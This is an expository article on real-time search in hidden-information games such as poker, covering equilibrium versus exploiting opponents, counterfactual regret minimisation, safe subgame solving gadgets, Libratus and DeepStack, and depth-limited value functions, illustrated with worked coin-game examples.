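# Real-time search in games of hidden information, and its use to exploit a particular opponent

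## What does it mean to play well against a perfect opponent, and against a flawed one?

In a game of hidden information, players must act without knowing everything about their position. A poker player cannot see the other player's cards, and a bidder in an auction does not know what the object is worth to the other bidders. Programs that play such games well usually prepare a rough strategy, or at least a rough way of valuing positions, before play begins. During play they use real-time search, spending a few seconds on each decision to solve the part of the game just ahead. The standard test for real-time search is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a betting game in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that its program beat professional players over 44,000 hands. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving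 for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the search methods behind Libratus, the first program to defeat top human players at the game.

Both programs were designed to play a strategy that no opponent could beat. Later research uses the same methods to exploit particular opponents whose habits are known or can be guessed. These two goals conflict even in a game where each player has only two choices.

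### Positions, information and strategies

Most of the theory covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. A game tree represents everything that can happen. Each branch is a player's action or a chance event, such as the deal of a card, and each leaf has a payoff.

In poker, unlike chess, a player often cannot tell which point of the game tree they have reached. An information set contains all the positions that look the same to the player who has to act. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the queen knows only that the opponent has the jack or the king. Those two positions form one information set. Because the player must treat them alike, a strategy assigns a probability to every legal action at each information set, not at each position. The probabilities matter because predictable play reveals information.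 If a player bets only with strong cards, for example, the opponent knows to fold when that player bets.

A public state contains all the positions consistent with what every player has seen. In hold'em, the shared cards and the betting so far determine the public state, and the private cards vary within it. A player's range is the probability of each private holding in that public state, which an outside observer could work out from the player's strategy up to then. Before any shared card appears, a hold'em range covers 1,326 pairs of cards. Each bet changes the range because a player bets more often with some holdings than with others.

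### A game of two coins

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a lopsided version of matching pennies that is small enough to solve by hand. Player 2 picks heads or tails, then player 1 picks without seeing that choice. Player 1 wins 1 if both chose heads, 2 if both chose tails, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins.

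| Player 1's winnings | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks heads | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 picks tails | 0 | 2 |

When it is player 1's turn, the game is in one of two positions, and both belong to the same information set and the same public state. Player 2's range there is player 2's probability of having picked each side.

Suppose player 1 picks heads with probability q. Against heads this earns q on average, and against tails it earns 2(1 − q). An opponent who knew q would choose whichever is smaller, so the smaller number is all that player 1 can count on. Raising q lifts the first and lowers the second, and the guarantee is therefore greatest where the two meet:

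q = 2(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3 and a guaranteed 2/3 per game.

The calculation for player 2 is similar. If player 2 picks heads with probability r, then player 1 can earn r by choosing heads or 2(1 − r) by choosing tails. Player 2 wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens at r = 2/3, where player 1 again earns 2/3. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

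### Value, exploitability and gain

The coin game contains all the general definitions. Write u₁(σ₁, σ₂) for player 1's expected winnings when the players use strategies σ₁ and σ₂. A best response to a strategy is any strategy that earns the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Zero-sum games can have many equilibria, but all of them give player 1 the same expected winnings, and this number is the value of the game, v. It equals both the most that player 1 can guarantee and the least to which player 2 can hold player 1:

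v = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

Two measures follow from the value. The definitions here are those of Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, written out for player 1:

exploitability of σ₁ = v − min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

gain of σ₁ against σ₂ = u₁(σ₁, σ₂) − v.

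Exploitability is how far a strategy's expected payoff against a perfect opponent falls below the game's value. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly for equilibrium strategies. Gain is how far a strategy's expected payoff against a given opponent exceeds the game's value, and it can be negative. The largest possible gain against an opponent equals that opponent's exploitability. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε.

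Now suppose player 2 picks heads 80% of the time. Playing heads then earns player 1 an average of 0.8, and playing tails earns 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The equilibrium strategy mixes them two to one and earns 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3, the same as before. Because it earns 2/3 whether player 2 picks heads or tails, it earns 2/3 against every mixture of the two. This protects player 1 from a clever opponent, but it also stops player 1 from profiting from a careless opponent's mistakes.

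The best response is to pick heads every time, which earns 0.8, a gain of about 0.13. But this strategy earns nothing if the opponent switches to tails, so its exploitability is 2/3, five times the gain. Smaller shifts toward heads have the same ratio of exploitability to gain. For example, picking heads with probability 0.8 earns 0.72 against the habitual opponent and 0.4 against the worst one, for a gain of about 0.05 and an exploitability of about 0.27.

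Whether it is worth risking five units to gain one depends on how far player 1 trusts the 80% figure. The bet can fail even if the opponent isn't clever. Always picking heads earns exactly r, the opponent's true frequency of heads, so if r is 60%, player 1 earns less than the 2/3 that the equilibrium strategy would earn. One way to balance exploitation against safety is the restricted Nash response, which is the best strategy against an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays perfectly.

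### The same conflict in poker

The coin game exaggerates in one respect, because its equilibrium strategy never profits from an opponent's mistake, whereas in poker some mistakes lose money against any competent play. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) measured how much of the available profit an equilibrium strategy collects in limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes. They played Cepheus, a nearly perfect strategy they had computed, against a decade of older programs, and calculated what a best response would win from most of the same programs. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g.

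| Older program | A best response wins (mbb/g) | Cepheus wins (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |

Near-equilibrium play won less than a tenth of the most that could be won from each of these programs, and less than a twentieth from Hyperborean 2009. The best-response figures are upper limits, since calculating them takes complete knowledge of the opponent's strategy, which no player has during a match, but the gap is still wide. Match results also reveal little about exploitability. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did, yet it was the easiest of all these programs to exploit.

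Cepheus did better against people. Visitors to a public website played it for two years, and even the best fifth of the regular players lost 87 mbb/g, more than the 50 that a professional commonly hopes to win from a weaker opponent. So equilibrium play can win a respectable amount from flawed opponents without identifying their flaws.

### How programs approximate an equilibrium

A line of algebra solves the coin game. For large games, the dominant method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Two copies of the program play each other repeatedly. At every information set, each copy keeps a running total of regret for each action, meaning how much more it would have earned by always choosing that action there. On the next round, it plays each action with a probability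 proportional to its positive regret, or chooses evenly if no action has positive regret.

The word "counterfactual" refers to how the method values an information set. The counterfactual value of information set I to a player is

v(I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) u(h) / Σ π₋ᵢ(h), with both sums over the positions h in I.

Here u(h) is the player's expected payoff from position h, and π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to h. The weights leave out the player's own earlier choices, so the formula gives the payoff the player would expect after deliberately steering towards I. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that without this weighting, learning would stall at information sets that the player's current strategy rarely visits. To get the regret it adds for an action, CFR subtracts v(I) from the action's counterfactual value and multiplies the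 difference by the total weight, Σ π₋ᵢ(h).

In the coin game, both copies begin by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. For player 1, heads then has a counterfactual value of 0.5 and tails of 1, while the even mixture earns 0.75. The regret is therefore +0.25 for tails and −0.25 for heads, so player 1 plays only tails in round two. Player 2 has learned to play only heads. Player 1 loses that round, which adds 1 to the regret for heads, so player 1 plays heads with probability 0.75 in round three and with certainty in round four. The strategies keep changing in response to each other, but their average over all rounds approaches heads with probability 2/3 for both players.

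Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this works in any two-player zero-sum game in which the players never forget what they knew. If both players' average regret is below ε, then their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. After T rounds, a player's average regret is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the spread between the best and worst payoffs, |I| the number of the player's information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the guaranteed error thus takes four times as many rounds. The method is thrifty with memory: it stores a few numbers per action at each information set, so its needs grow in proportion to the number of information sets, where efficient linear programming needs memory that grows with the square.

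A variant called CFR+ resets any negative regret total to zero after each round. An action that did badly in earlier rounds can then return as soon as it proves useful, without first offsetting its accumulated negative regret. In the coin game, player 2 stops playing tails after the first round and returns to it in round seven under plain CFR, but in round four under CFR+.

### Games too large to solve, and blueprints

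In 2015, limit hold'em was roughly the largest game this method could handle as a whole. It has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging hands that differ only in their suits. Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ on 200 computers for 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single processor core. Uncompressed, the data would have filled 262 terabytes. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, so low that a perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years could not reliably make a profit.

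No-limit hold'em is too large for the same treatment. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets in the version that programs played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where each player starts with $20,000 and may bet any whole number of dollars above a minimum. Running standard CFR on it would take about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory, and one yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

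The usual answer is to solve a smaller game that resembles the real one. Such an abstraction may treat similar hands as identical or allow only a few bet sizes. Johanson doubted that a player gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the cards of limit hold'em into ten groups per betting round, which cut the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 57 million. Their strategy was nearly perfect in this reduced game, but it may be far from perfect in the full game, where an opponent can use every distinction that the abstraction erased. Moravčík and colleagues reported that four no-limit programs built on abstractions, including some leading entries in the 2016 competition, could each be beaten by more than 3,000 mbb/g, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

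Brown and Sandholm call the solution of an abstraction, or any other approximate strategy for the whole game, a blueprint. A program can play its blueprint anywhere in the game, but the quality is uneven. The program can improve on it by re-solving, which means computing a new strategy for the subgame it has reached. A subgame is the part of the game that follows from the current public state, including every hidden position that state contains. CFR is used for re-solving too, under a tight time limit. Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, ran it on a depth-limited no-limit hold'em tree of over a billion histories, and each round took roughly 50 milliseconds. At that speed, five seconds allows about a hundred rounds, compared with the 1,579 that Cepheus needed.

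### The test games

Researchers test search methods on games of very different sizes, because they can calculate exploitability exactly only in the smaller ones.

**Leduc hold'em** is a poker game played with a six-card deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and the players have one round of betting before a shared card is revealed and another after. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise, the higher private card wins. The game has only 288 information sets.

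**Flop hold'em** is played with the full deck, like Texas hold'em, but ends after two betting rounds, one before and one after the first three shared cards (the "flop") are dealt.

**Heads-up no-limit hold'em** is the full two-player game. Three shared cards are dealt together, then two more one at a time. There is a betting round before the first three cards and after each deal. A player may bet any amount up to their whole stack.

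**Goofspiel** is a bidding game in which both players hold cards numbered from 1 up to some limit. In each round, they each secretly bid one card for a prize. In the version with hidden information, they learn who won the round but not which card the other player played.

In **Battleships**, each player hides ships on a private grid, then the players take turns firing at each other's grids, learning only whether each shot hit. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) uses a two-by-two board with one single-square ship and a five-by-five board with two ships. The five-by-five board already allows more than 10⁵⁰ different courses of play.

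## Why can a player not simply search from the current position?

A chess program searches forward from the position on the board. The best next move doesn't depend on the moves that led there or the positions that the players avoided. Brown and Sandholm note that nearly every strong program for games like chess and Go has relied on this property. In checkers, researchers even used it to split the game into pieces and solve them separately.

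A poker player does not know which position the game is in, so a program can instead search from every position in the public state at once. It works out both players' ranges from its own strategy so far and from the blueprint, which it assumes the opponent has followed. It then adds a chance move at the top of the subgame, which deals the hidden positions with those probabilities, and solves the result as if it were a complete game. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving. It is simple and often plays well, but it can turn a perfect strategy into a very bad one.

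### What goes wrong in the coin game

In equilibrium, player 2 picks heads two times in three. Suppose player 1 assumes this. Heads, tails and any mixture of the two then earn player 1 the same average, 2/3, so every strategy solves the subgame. A solver might return the equilibrium mixture, but it could equally return "always heads", whose exploitability of 2/3 is the highest possible in this game.

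Player 1's assumption was correct, so better information about the opponent would not have helped. Kubicek and colleagues point out that slightly different assumptions do no better. If player 1 thinks the probability of heads is slightly above 2/3, the only solution is to always play heads, and if slightly below, to always play tails.

The problem is that the added chance move deals heads two times in three whatever player 1 does, whereas a real opponent chose the coin's side and could have chosen differently. Player 1's equilibrium mixture is meant to give player 2 no reason to change that choice, but in this subgame the choice is already out of player 2's hands.

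Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, measured how exploitable unsafe solving can make a strategy in Leduc hold'em. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, discarded its strategy for the second betting round and rebuilt that part by unsafe solving. Running the solver for longer did not recover the equilibrium. The rebuilt strategy's exploitability levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand, in a game where each player starts by betting one chip.

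The right strategy in a subgame can also depend on parts of the game that play never reached. Brown and Sandholm show this with a game in which player 1 sees how a coin lands and then either sells it or plays on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side. A correct guess costs player 1 a dollar, and a wrong one earns player 1 a dollar. Suppose that selling is worth $0.50 to player 1 when the coin shows heads and −$0.50 when it shows tails. Player 2 should then guess heads 25% of the time, because this makes playing on worth the same to player 1 as selling, whichever side came up. If the two sale values are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though player 1 did not sell and the guessing subgame is unchanged.

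### The re-solving gadget

A safe method has to let the opponent reconsider its earlier choices without searching the whole game again. Burch and colleagues found that one number for each of the opponent's information sets at the top of the subgame is enough. The number is the opponent's counterfactual value at that information set when it plays a best response to the blueprint. With player 1 as the searching player, the gadget game works as follows:

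1. A chance move picks a position at the top of the subgame. The probabilities take account of chance and player 1's earlier choices, but not player 2's.
2. Player 2, who knows only what it would know in the real game, decides whether to stop or continue.
3. If player 2 stops, the game ends and player 2 receives the stored value for its information set. If player 2 continues, the original subgame follows unchanged.

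The program solves this game, plays player 1's part of the solution, and discards player 2's. Since player 2 can continue with some holdings and stop with others, player 1 has to prepare for any range, not just the one in the blueprint.

Suppose player 1's blueprint for the coin game is to pick heads half the time. Player 1 then earns 0.5 on average if player 2 picked heads and 2 × 0.5 = 1 if player 2 picked tails. A perfect opponent picks heads, so the blueprint guarantees 0.5 and its exploitability is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. If player 2 stops in the gadget game, they lose those same amounts, 0.5 after heads and 1 after tails.

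Now let player 1 pick heads with a new probability q. Continuing costs player 2 q after heads and 2(1 − q) after tails, and player 2 will continue wherever that is cheaper than stopping. To earn as much as the blueprint in both cases, player 1 needs

q ≥ 0.5 and 2(1 − q) ≥ 1.

The second condition limits q to at most 1/2, so the only solution is q = 1/2, the blueprint itself. The search is therefore safe here but does not improve on the blueprint. The gadget rules out the equilibrium strategy, q = 2/3, because that strategy earns only 2/3 after tails, where the blueprint earned 1.

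### Why the result is no more exploitable than the blueprint

Let σ be player 1's blueprint, and let σ′ be the strategy that follows the gadget's solution inside the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else. The safety theorem is

exploitability of σ′ ≤ exploitability of σ.

The proof has two steps, and the first concerns the gadget game. Player 2 can always stop, so it gets at least the stored value at every information set. Player 1 can always play the blueprint, and then continuing gives player 2 no more than the stored value. In equilibrium, player 2 therefore gets exactly the stored value at every information set, so it cannot gain by continuing against player 1's new strategy.

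The second step extends this result to the start of the full game. A perfect opponent can compute its best response by working backwards from the end of the game. Wherever it acts, it takes the largest available value, and wherever chance or player 1 acts, it takes a weighted average. Player 1's strategy outside the subgame has not changed, so neither have the weights there. If none of the values at the top of the subgame has risen, then no maximum or average further up can rise, so the opponent's best-response value at the start of the game is no higher than before.

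The theorem assumes exact values and an exact solution. Burch and colleagues also bounded the harm from approximation. If the opponent has n information sets at the top of the subgame, then exploitability rises by at most

(n − 1)ε_S + ε_R,

where ε_S bounds how much the opponent could still gain at any of those information sets under the original strategies, and ε_R is the error in solving the gadget game. The guarantee covers a player who solves the gadget for an equilibrium, and it lapses if the player uses the search to exploit a model of the opponent instead.

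Re-solving was originally meant to save memory. A program can store the early part of a strategy with a few numbers for each subgame, and rebuild the strategy for a subgame when play reaches it. In the Leduc test where exploitability stalled at 0.08 chips with unsafe solving, the gadget brought it towards zero as the solver ran, and each run took only about 0.1% longer. Burch and colleagues also used re-solving to compute strategies piece by piece. They calculated that this method could solve limit hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes of memory instead of hundreds of terabytes, although the computation would have taken too long at the time.

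Re-solving also improved a weak strategy. Burch and colleagues computed a Leduc blueprint in an abstraction that hid some differences between shared cards, so the blueprint was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. After 2,000 rounds of CFR, re-solving with the gadget reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving left it at about 0.39. But unsafe solving won about 0.004 chips per hand more than the gadget in direct play against the original blueprint, where unsafe solving's assumption about the opponent was true.

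### Max-margin solving

The re-solving gadget gives player 1 no reason to do better than the blueprint, so the blueprint is always one of its solutions. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, proposed making the improvement as large as possible. For each of the opponent's information sets I at the top of the subgame, define

margin at I = player 2's best-response value at I against the blueprint − its best-response value at I against the new strategy.

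The subgame margin is the smallest of these margins. Re-solving only ensures that it is not negative, whereas max-margin solving computes the strategy that makes it largest.

In the max-margin gadget, player 2 chooses which information set to start from and has no option to stop. A chance move then picks a position within that set. The program subtracts that set's stored value from player 2's payoffs, so that a best response to the blueprint scores zero wherever player 2 starts. Player 2 will start where player 1 has improved least, so player 1 does well only by raising that smallest improvement.

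Ha (2016), who co-wrote the max-margin paper, gives the proof and the experiments in the master's thesis *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker*. If the opponent's best response reaches the subgame through information set I, then exploitability falls by at least the subgame margin times the probability that chance and player 1's strategy lead to I.

The experiments used Nyx, which had come second in a no-limit event at the 2014 computer poker competition. Ha and colleagues re-solved about 2,000 subgames at the start of the last betting round, with 10,000 rounds of CFR+ each. The average subgame margin, in mbb/g, was −518.5 with unsafe solving, 8.8 with the re-solving gadget and 101.5 with max-margin. Each margin describes the worst information set in its subgame and shows how much an opponent might gain by steering towards it. A large negative margin does not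 prove that the whole strategy has become more exploitable.

Max-margin solving doesn't help in the coin game. The margin after heads is q − 0.5, and the margin after tails is 2(1 − q) − 1 = 1 − 2q. Raising q increases the first margin and lowers the second. The smaller margin is largest at q = 1/2, where both are zero, so the solution is again the blueprint.

### Reach subgame solving and the opponent's earlier mistakes

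Both gadgets protect player 1's earnings of 1 after tails, although no sensible opponent would pick tails against this blueprint, because player 2 loses only 0.5 by picking heads. Brown and Sandholm call the difference of 0.5 a gift. Player 1 can safely give back part of a gift, as long as picking tails does not become better for player 2 than picking heads was.

Their method, reach subgame solving, looks back along the path to each of the opponent's information sets. Wherever the opponent could have taken a better action, it adds the difference to the margin:

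reach margin at I = margin at I + the sum of the gifts on the path to I.

In the coin game, the path to heads contains no gift and the path to tails contains a gift of 0.5. The reach margins are therefore

after heads: q − 0.5

after tails: 2(1 − q) − 1 + 0.5 = 2(1 − q) − 0.5.

The smaller of the two reach margins is largest where q = 2(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3, player 1's equilibrium strategy. Both margins then equal 1/6, the blueprint's exploitability, and the new exploitability is zero. The method succeeds because both margins now use the same baseline of 0.5. Maximising the smaller margin is therefore the same as maximising the smaller of q and 2(1 − q), which is how player 1 would solve the full game.

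The re-solving gadget can also include gifts, which raise the payoff for stopping. Player 2 then loses only 0.5 by stopping after tails, so player 1 needs q ≥ 0.5 and 2(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. Any q from 1/2 to 3/4 satisfies both conditions. Every strategy in this range is at least as safe as the blueprint, but only q = 2/3 is perfect.

Gifts are harder to measure in larger games. The coin game has a single subgame, so the gift is exactly 0.5. In poker, the opponent's better alternative may lead to another subgame, where the program would also have searched and might have reduced the opponent's payoff. The gift would then be smaller than the blueprint suggests. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm counted only alternatives that end the game immediately, because search cannot change the value of those. By that cautious measure, the gift in the coin game would be zero and player 1 would be back at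 q = 1/2.

One mistake can also lead to many subgames. After a bad bet before the flop, the game may continue with any of 1,755 different flops. The amounts the program gives back in these subgames, weighted by the chance of reaching each, must not add up to more than the opponent gave away.

### How much the methods improve a poker strategy

Brown and Sandholm tested all of these methods in poker games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. In a version of flop hold'em with a few bet sizes, they computed blueprints that sorted the hands on the flop into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. They then solved each subgame after the flop without grouping hands. The table gives the exploitability of the combined strategies in mbb/g.

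| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Re-solving gadget | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach max-margin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Reach re-solving with estimated values | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

With the two coarser blueprints, unsafe solving did far better than the re-solving gadget, but it made the finest blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. The safe methods improved on the blueprint every time, but by less. Gifts added little to max-margin, partly because the program had to spread them over so many flops. When Brown and Sandholm multiplied the gifts by 1,755, ignoring the limit on the total, exploitability fell a little further in all their games. But in one game, multiplying them by 100,000 gave a worse result than using no gifts.

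The safe gadgets take their stopping payoffs from a best response to the blueprint. If the blueprint is weak, those payoffs are high for the opponent, and player 1 has an easy standard to meet. Brown and Sandholm's method, in the last row of the table, instead uses estimates of what the opponent would get if both sides played well. It does not guarantee a result at least as safe as the blueprint. However, they proved that max-margin solving with such estimates has an exploitability at most 2Δ above the best that any change within the subgames could achieve, where Δ is the largest error in the estimates.

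This works because a crude abstraction can estimate values much better than it chooses actions. One abstraction of flop hold'em, 0.02% of the size of the full game, produced a strategy for player 1 that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 mbb/g. Yet it estimated that player 2 wins 35 mbb/g under perfect play, close to the true value of 37.

Brown and Sandholm also allowed for errors in the estimates by drawing each stopping payoff from a range of plausible values. Suppose the opponent's estimated values at two information sets are 1 and 10. A strategy that lowers them to 0.99 and 9.99 passes the ordinary test, while one that changes them to 1.01 and 0 fails it. The second strategy is surely better if the estimates are at all uncertain, and the randomised payoffs lead the solver to choose it.

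### Nested solving and Libratus

A blueprint for no-limit poker contains only a few bet sizes, but an opponent may bet any amount. Before 2017, the leading programs used action translation, which treats an unfamiliar bet as a similar one that the blueprint includes. For example, a program might respond to a $101 bet as if it were $100.

Brown and Sandholm instead used nested subgame solving, in which the program solves a new subgame that begins with the opponent's actual bet. The solution became part of an enlarged blueprint, and the program repeated the process whenever the opponent made another unfamiliar bet. Each search has to start from the strategy that the previous one produced, because the ranges and stored values would otherwise come from a strategy the program no longer plays.

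They tested it in flop hold'em with bets of half the pot, three quarters of the pot and the full pot. One player's abstraction left out the three-quarter bet. With the best available form of action translation, that player's strategy had an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/g, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand. Nested re-solving reduced it to 150, and nested reach max-margin solving to 119. Unsafe solving reduced it to 148 but had to start from the decision before the unfamiliar bet, which makes the subgame larger. All of these searches used estimated values, so the safety theorem doesn't cover these large reductions, which are experimental results.

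Libratus used nested solving in January 2017 against four top specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em. It played the first two betting rounds from its blueprint. When it reached the third, it solved the rest of the game without grouping any cards, and it solved again after every later bet by its opponent. The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, and the players split $200,000 according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g, a margin that Brown and Sandholm report as significant at the 99.98% level. The match tested the whole program, so we cannot tell from the result how much of the margin came from search. DeepStack began searching earlier, using what *Student of Games* (2021) describes as continual re-solving, in which a program applies safe re-solving at every decision from the start of the game.

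### Choosing among the solutions of a gadget game

The safety theorem covers every solution of a gadget game, but some solutions are much better than others. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm studied this problem in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (January 2026). Their first example is matching pennies in which player 1 can also forfeit. Player 1 gains one point for a match, gets nothing for a mismatch, and loses one point for forfeiting, whatever player 2 picked. In equilibrium, player 1 plays heads and tails with equal probability and earns 0.5 points on average.

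Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and picks heads the other half. It earns 0 if player 2 picked heads and −0.5 if player 2 picked tails, so its exploitability is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The table below compares it with two other strategies.

| Player 1's strategy | Earns after heads | Earns after tails | Exploitability | Solves the re-solving gadget? | Solves the max-margin gadget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
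| Forfeit 1/2, heads 1/2 (blueprint) | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes | No |

All three strategies solve the re-solving gadget, because player 2 cannot gain by continuing against any of them. If player 2 always stops, player 1's choices in the subgame never affect the result, even if player 1 forfeits. In the real game, player 2 cannot stop, so player 1 loses points by forfeiting.

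Max-margin solving excludes both the forfeits and the equilibrium. It adds 0.75 to the blueprint's earnings after both heads and tails, so it preserves the blueprint's bias towards heads. Researchers had generally considered max-margin the better gadget, but DeepStack's developers found in early experiments that re-solving worked better. One common explanation was that the values used where the search stops were inaccurate. The forfeit example has no such values, so Kubíček and colleagues could show that max-margin's bias is enough to cause the problem. Obscuro, a program for dark chess, in which players see only part of the board, solves both gadgets and chooses between them by a rule of thumb.

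Kubíček and colleagues make player 2 enter every part of the subgame with at least a tiny probability, then let that probability shrink towards zero. Player 1 then has to play sensibly everywhere. In the forfeit game, this rules out forfeiting, which is worse than picking heads or tails whatever player 2 has done, and lowers the maximum exploitability from 1 to 0.5. They call this refined solution a gadget game sequential equilibrium. They proved that for every ordinary solution there is a refined one at least as good for player 1 at each of the opponent's information sets, so considering only refined solutions does not exclude the best ones.

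The relative sizes of the tiny probabilities also matter. Kubíček and colleagues call them the prior and recommend taking them from player 2's range in the blueprint. Unsafe solving relies on the same range, but here it only helps to choose among strategies that are already safe. Using the prior requires a small change to CFR at the decisions the gadget adds, where player 2's usual probabilities get a weight of 1 − ε and the prior gets a weight of ε. The main experiments used ε = 0.001.

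Kubíček and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and a small version of liar's dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. For each game they used 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and 20 random ones, and solved the subgames with 5,000 rounds of CFR. Adding a prior did not raise exploitability and often lowered it, in some cases by more than half compared with ordinary CFR. The re-solving gadget improved the most. Without a prior it often did worse than max-margin, but with one it did better than max-margin in Leduc hold'em. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved. Re-solving with the blueprint prior performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept its guarantee.

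The methods also played each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, with limited search depth. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and badly in liar's dice, and max-margin did the reverse. Re-solving with the blueprint prior did consistently well in both. These matches are weaker evidence than the exploitability measurements, since none of the programs played to exploit its opponent. The method has not been tested in full Texas hold'em or in combination with reach solving.

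When a gadget has only one solution, a better way of choosing among solutions cannot help. If a blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, both gadgets return that strategy, because any other would earn less against scissors. The half-heads blueprint in the coin game has the same problem, which gifts can solve but a prior cannot.

The guarantee also depends on solving the gadget accurately. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek and colleagues replaced CFR with neural networks that continue to learn during play. In small games, the re-solving gadget improved weak blueprints more than the other methods did, including unsafe solving. With the strongest blueprints for Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, it slightly increased exploitability. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that the networks had too little time to reach an equilibrium, and that errors in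 the estimated stopping payoffs and in the sampling of positions contributed to the increase.

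## What value should a position have where the search stops?

Libratus began searching only in the third betting round because each of its searches ran to the end of the game, and earlier in a hand the subgame is too large for that. Chess is also too large to search to the end, so chess programs stop after some number of moves and score each position where they stop with an estimate of how the game would end if both sides played well from there. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that exact scores are all a program needs to play perfectly in games like chess, but are not enough in a game of hidden information.

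### Why one number per position is not enough

Neither player in the coin game sees the other's choice, so it makes no difference who picks first. If player 1 picks first and searches only one move ahead, the search stops at two positions, one after heads and one after tails. Player 2's choice lies beyond the depth limit, so each position needs a value.

The obvious value is what player 1 would earn if player 2 played its equilibrium strategy, heads two times in three:

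after heads: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3

after tails: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2 = 2/3.

Both numbers are correct, but with them every strategy looks equally good, even "always heads", as in unsafe solving. CFR, which starts by picking each side half the time, would record no regret and keep playing that way.

The numbers don't account for player 2's ability to adapt. If player 1 picked heads every time, player 2 would switch to tails, and the position after heads would be worth nothing. The value of one position therefore depends on how often player 1 chooses the other. Similarly, in poker, the value of betting a strong hand depends on how often the player makes the same bet with a weak one.

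### Value functions that take ranges as input

One remedy is to value a whole public state together with both players' ranges. In the coin game, the public state after player 1's choice contains both positions, and player 1's range is the probability q of having picked heads. Player 2 then picks whichever side costs less, so player 1 earns on average

V(q) = the smaller of q and 2(1 − q).

This value is unique for every q, and it is highest at q = 2/3, the equilibrium strategy.

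CFR needs a separate value for each information set, here one for having picked heads and one for having picked tails. These values also change with the range:

| Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's best reply | Value after heads | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | Tails | 0 | 2 |

In round one, CFR picks each side half the time. The value function returns 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so player 1 picks only heads in round two. The function then returns 0 for heads and 2 for tails, and in round three player 1 picks heads with probability 0.25. The strategy keeps swinging, but the average probability of heads approaches 2/3. The search finds the right answer without looking at player 2's move, because the values change with player 1's strategy as they would if player 2 were responding to it.

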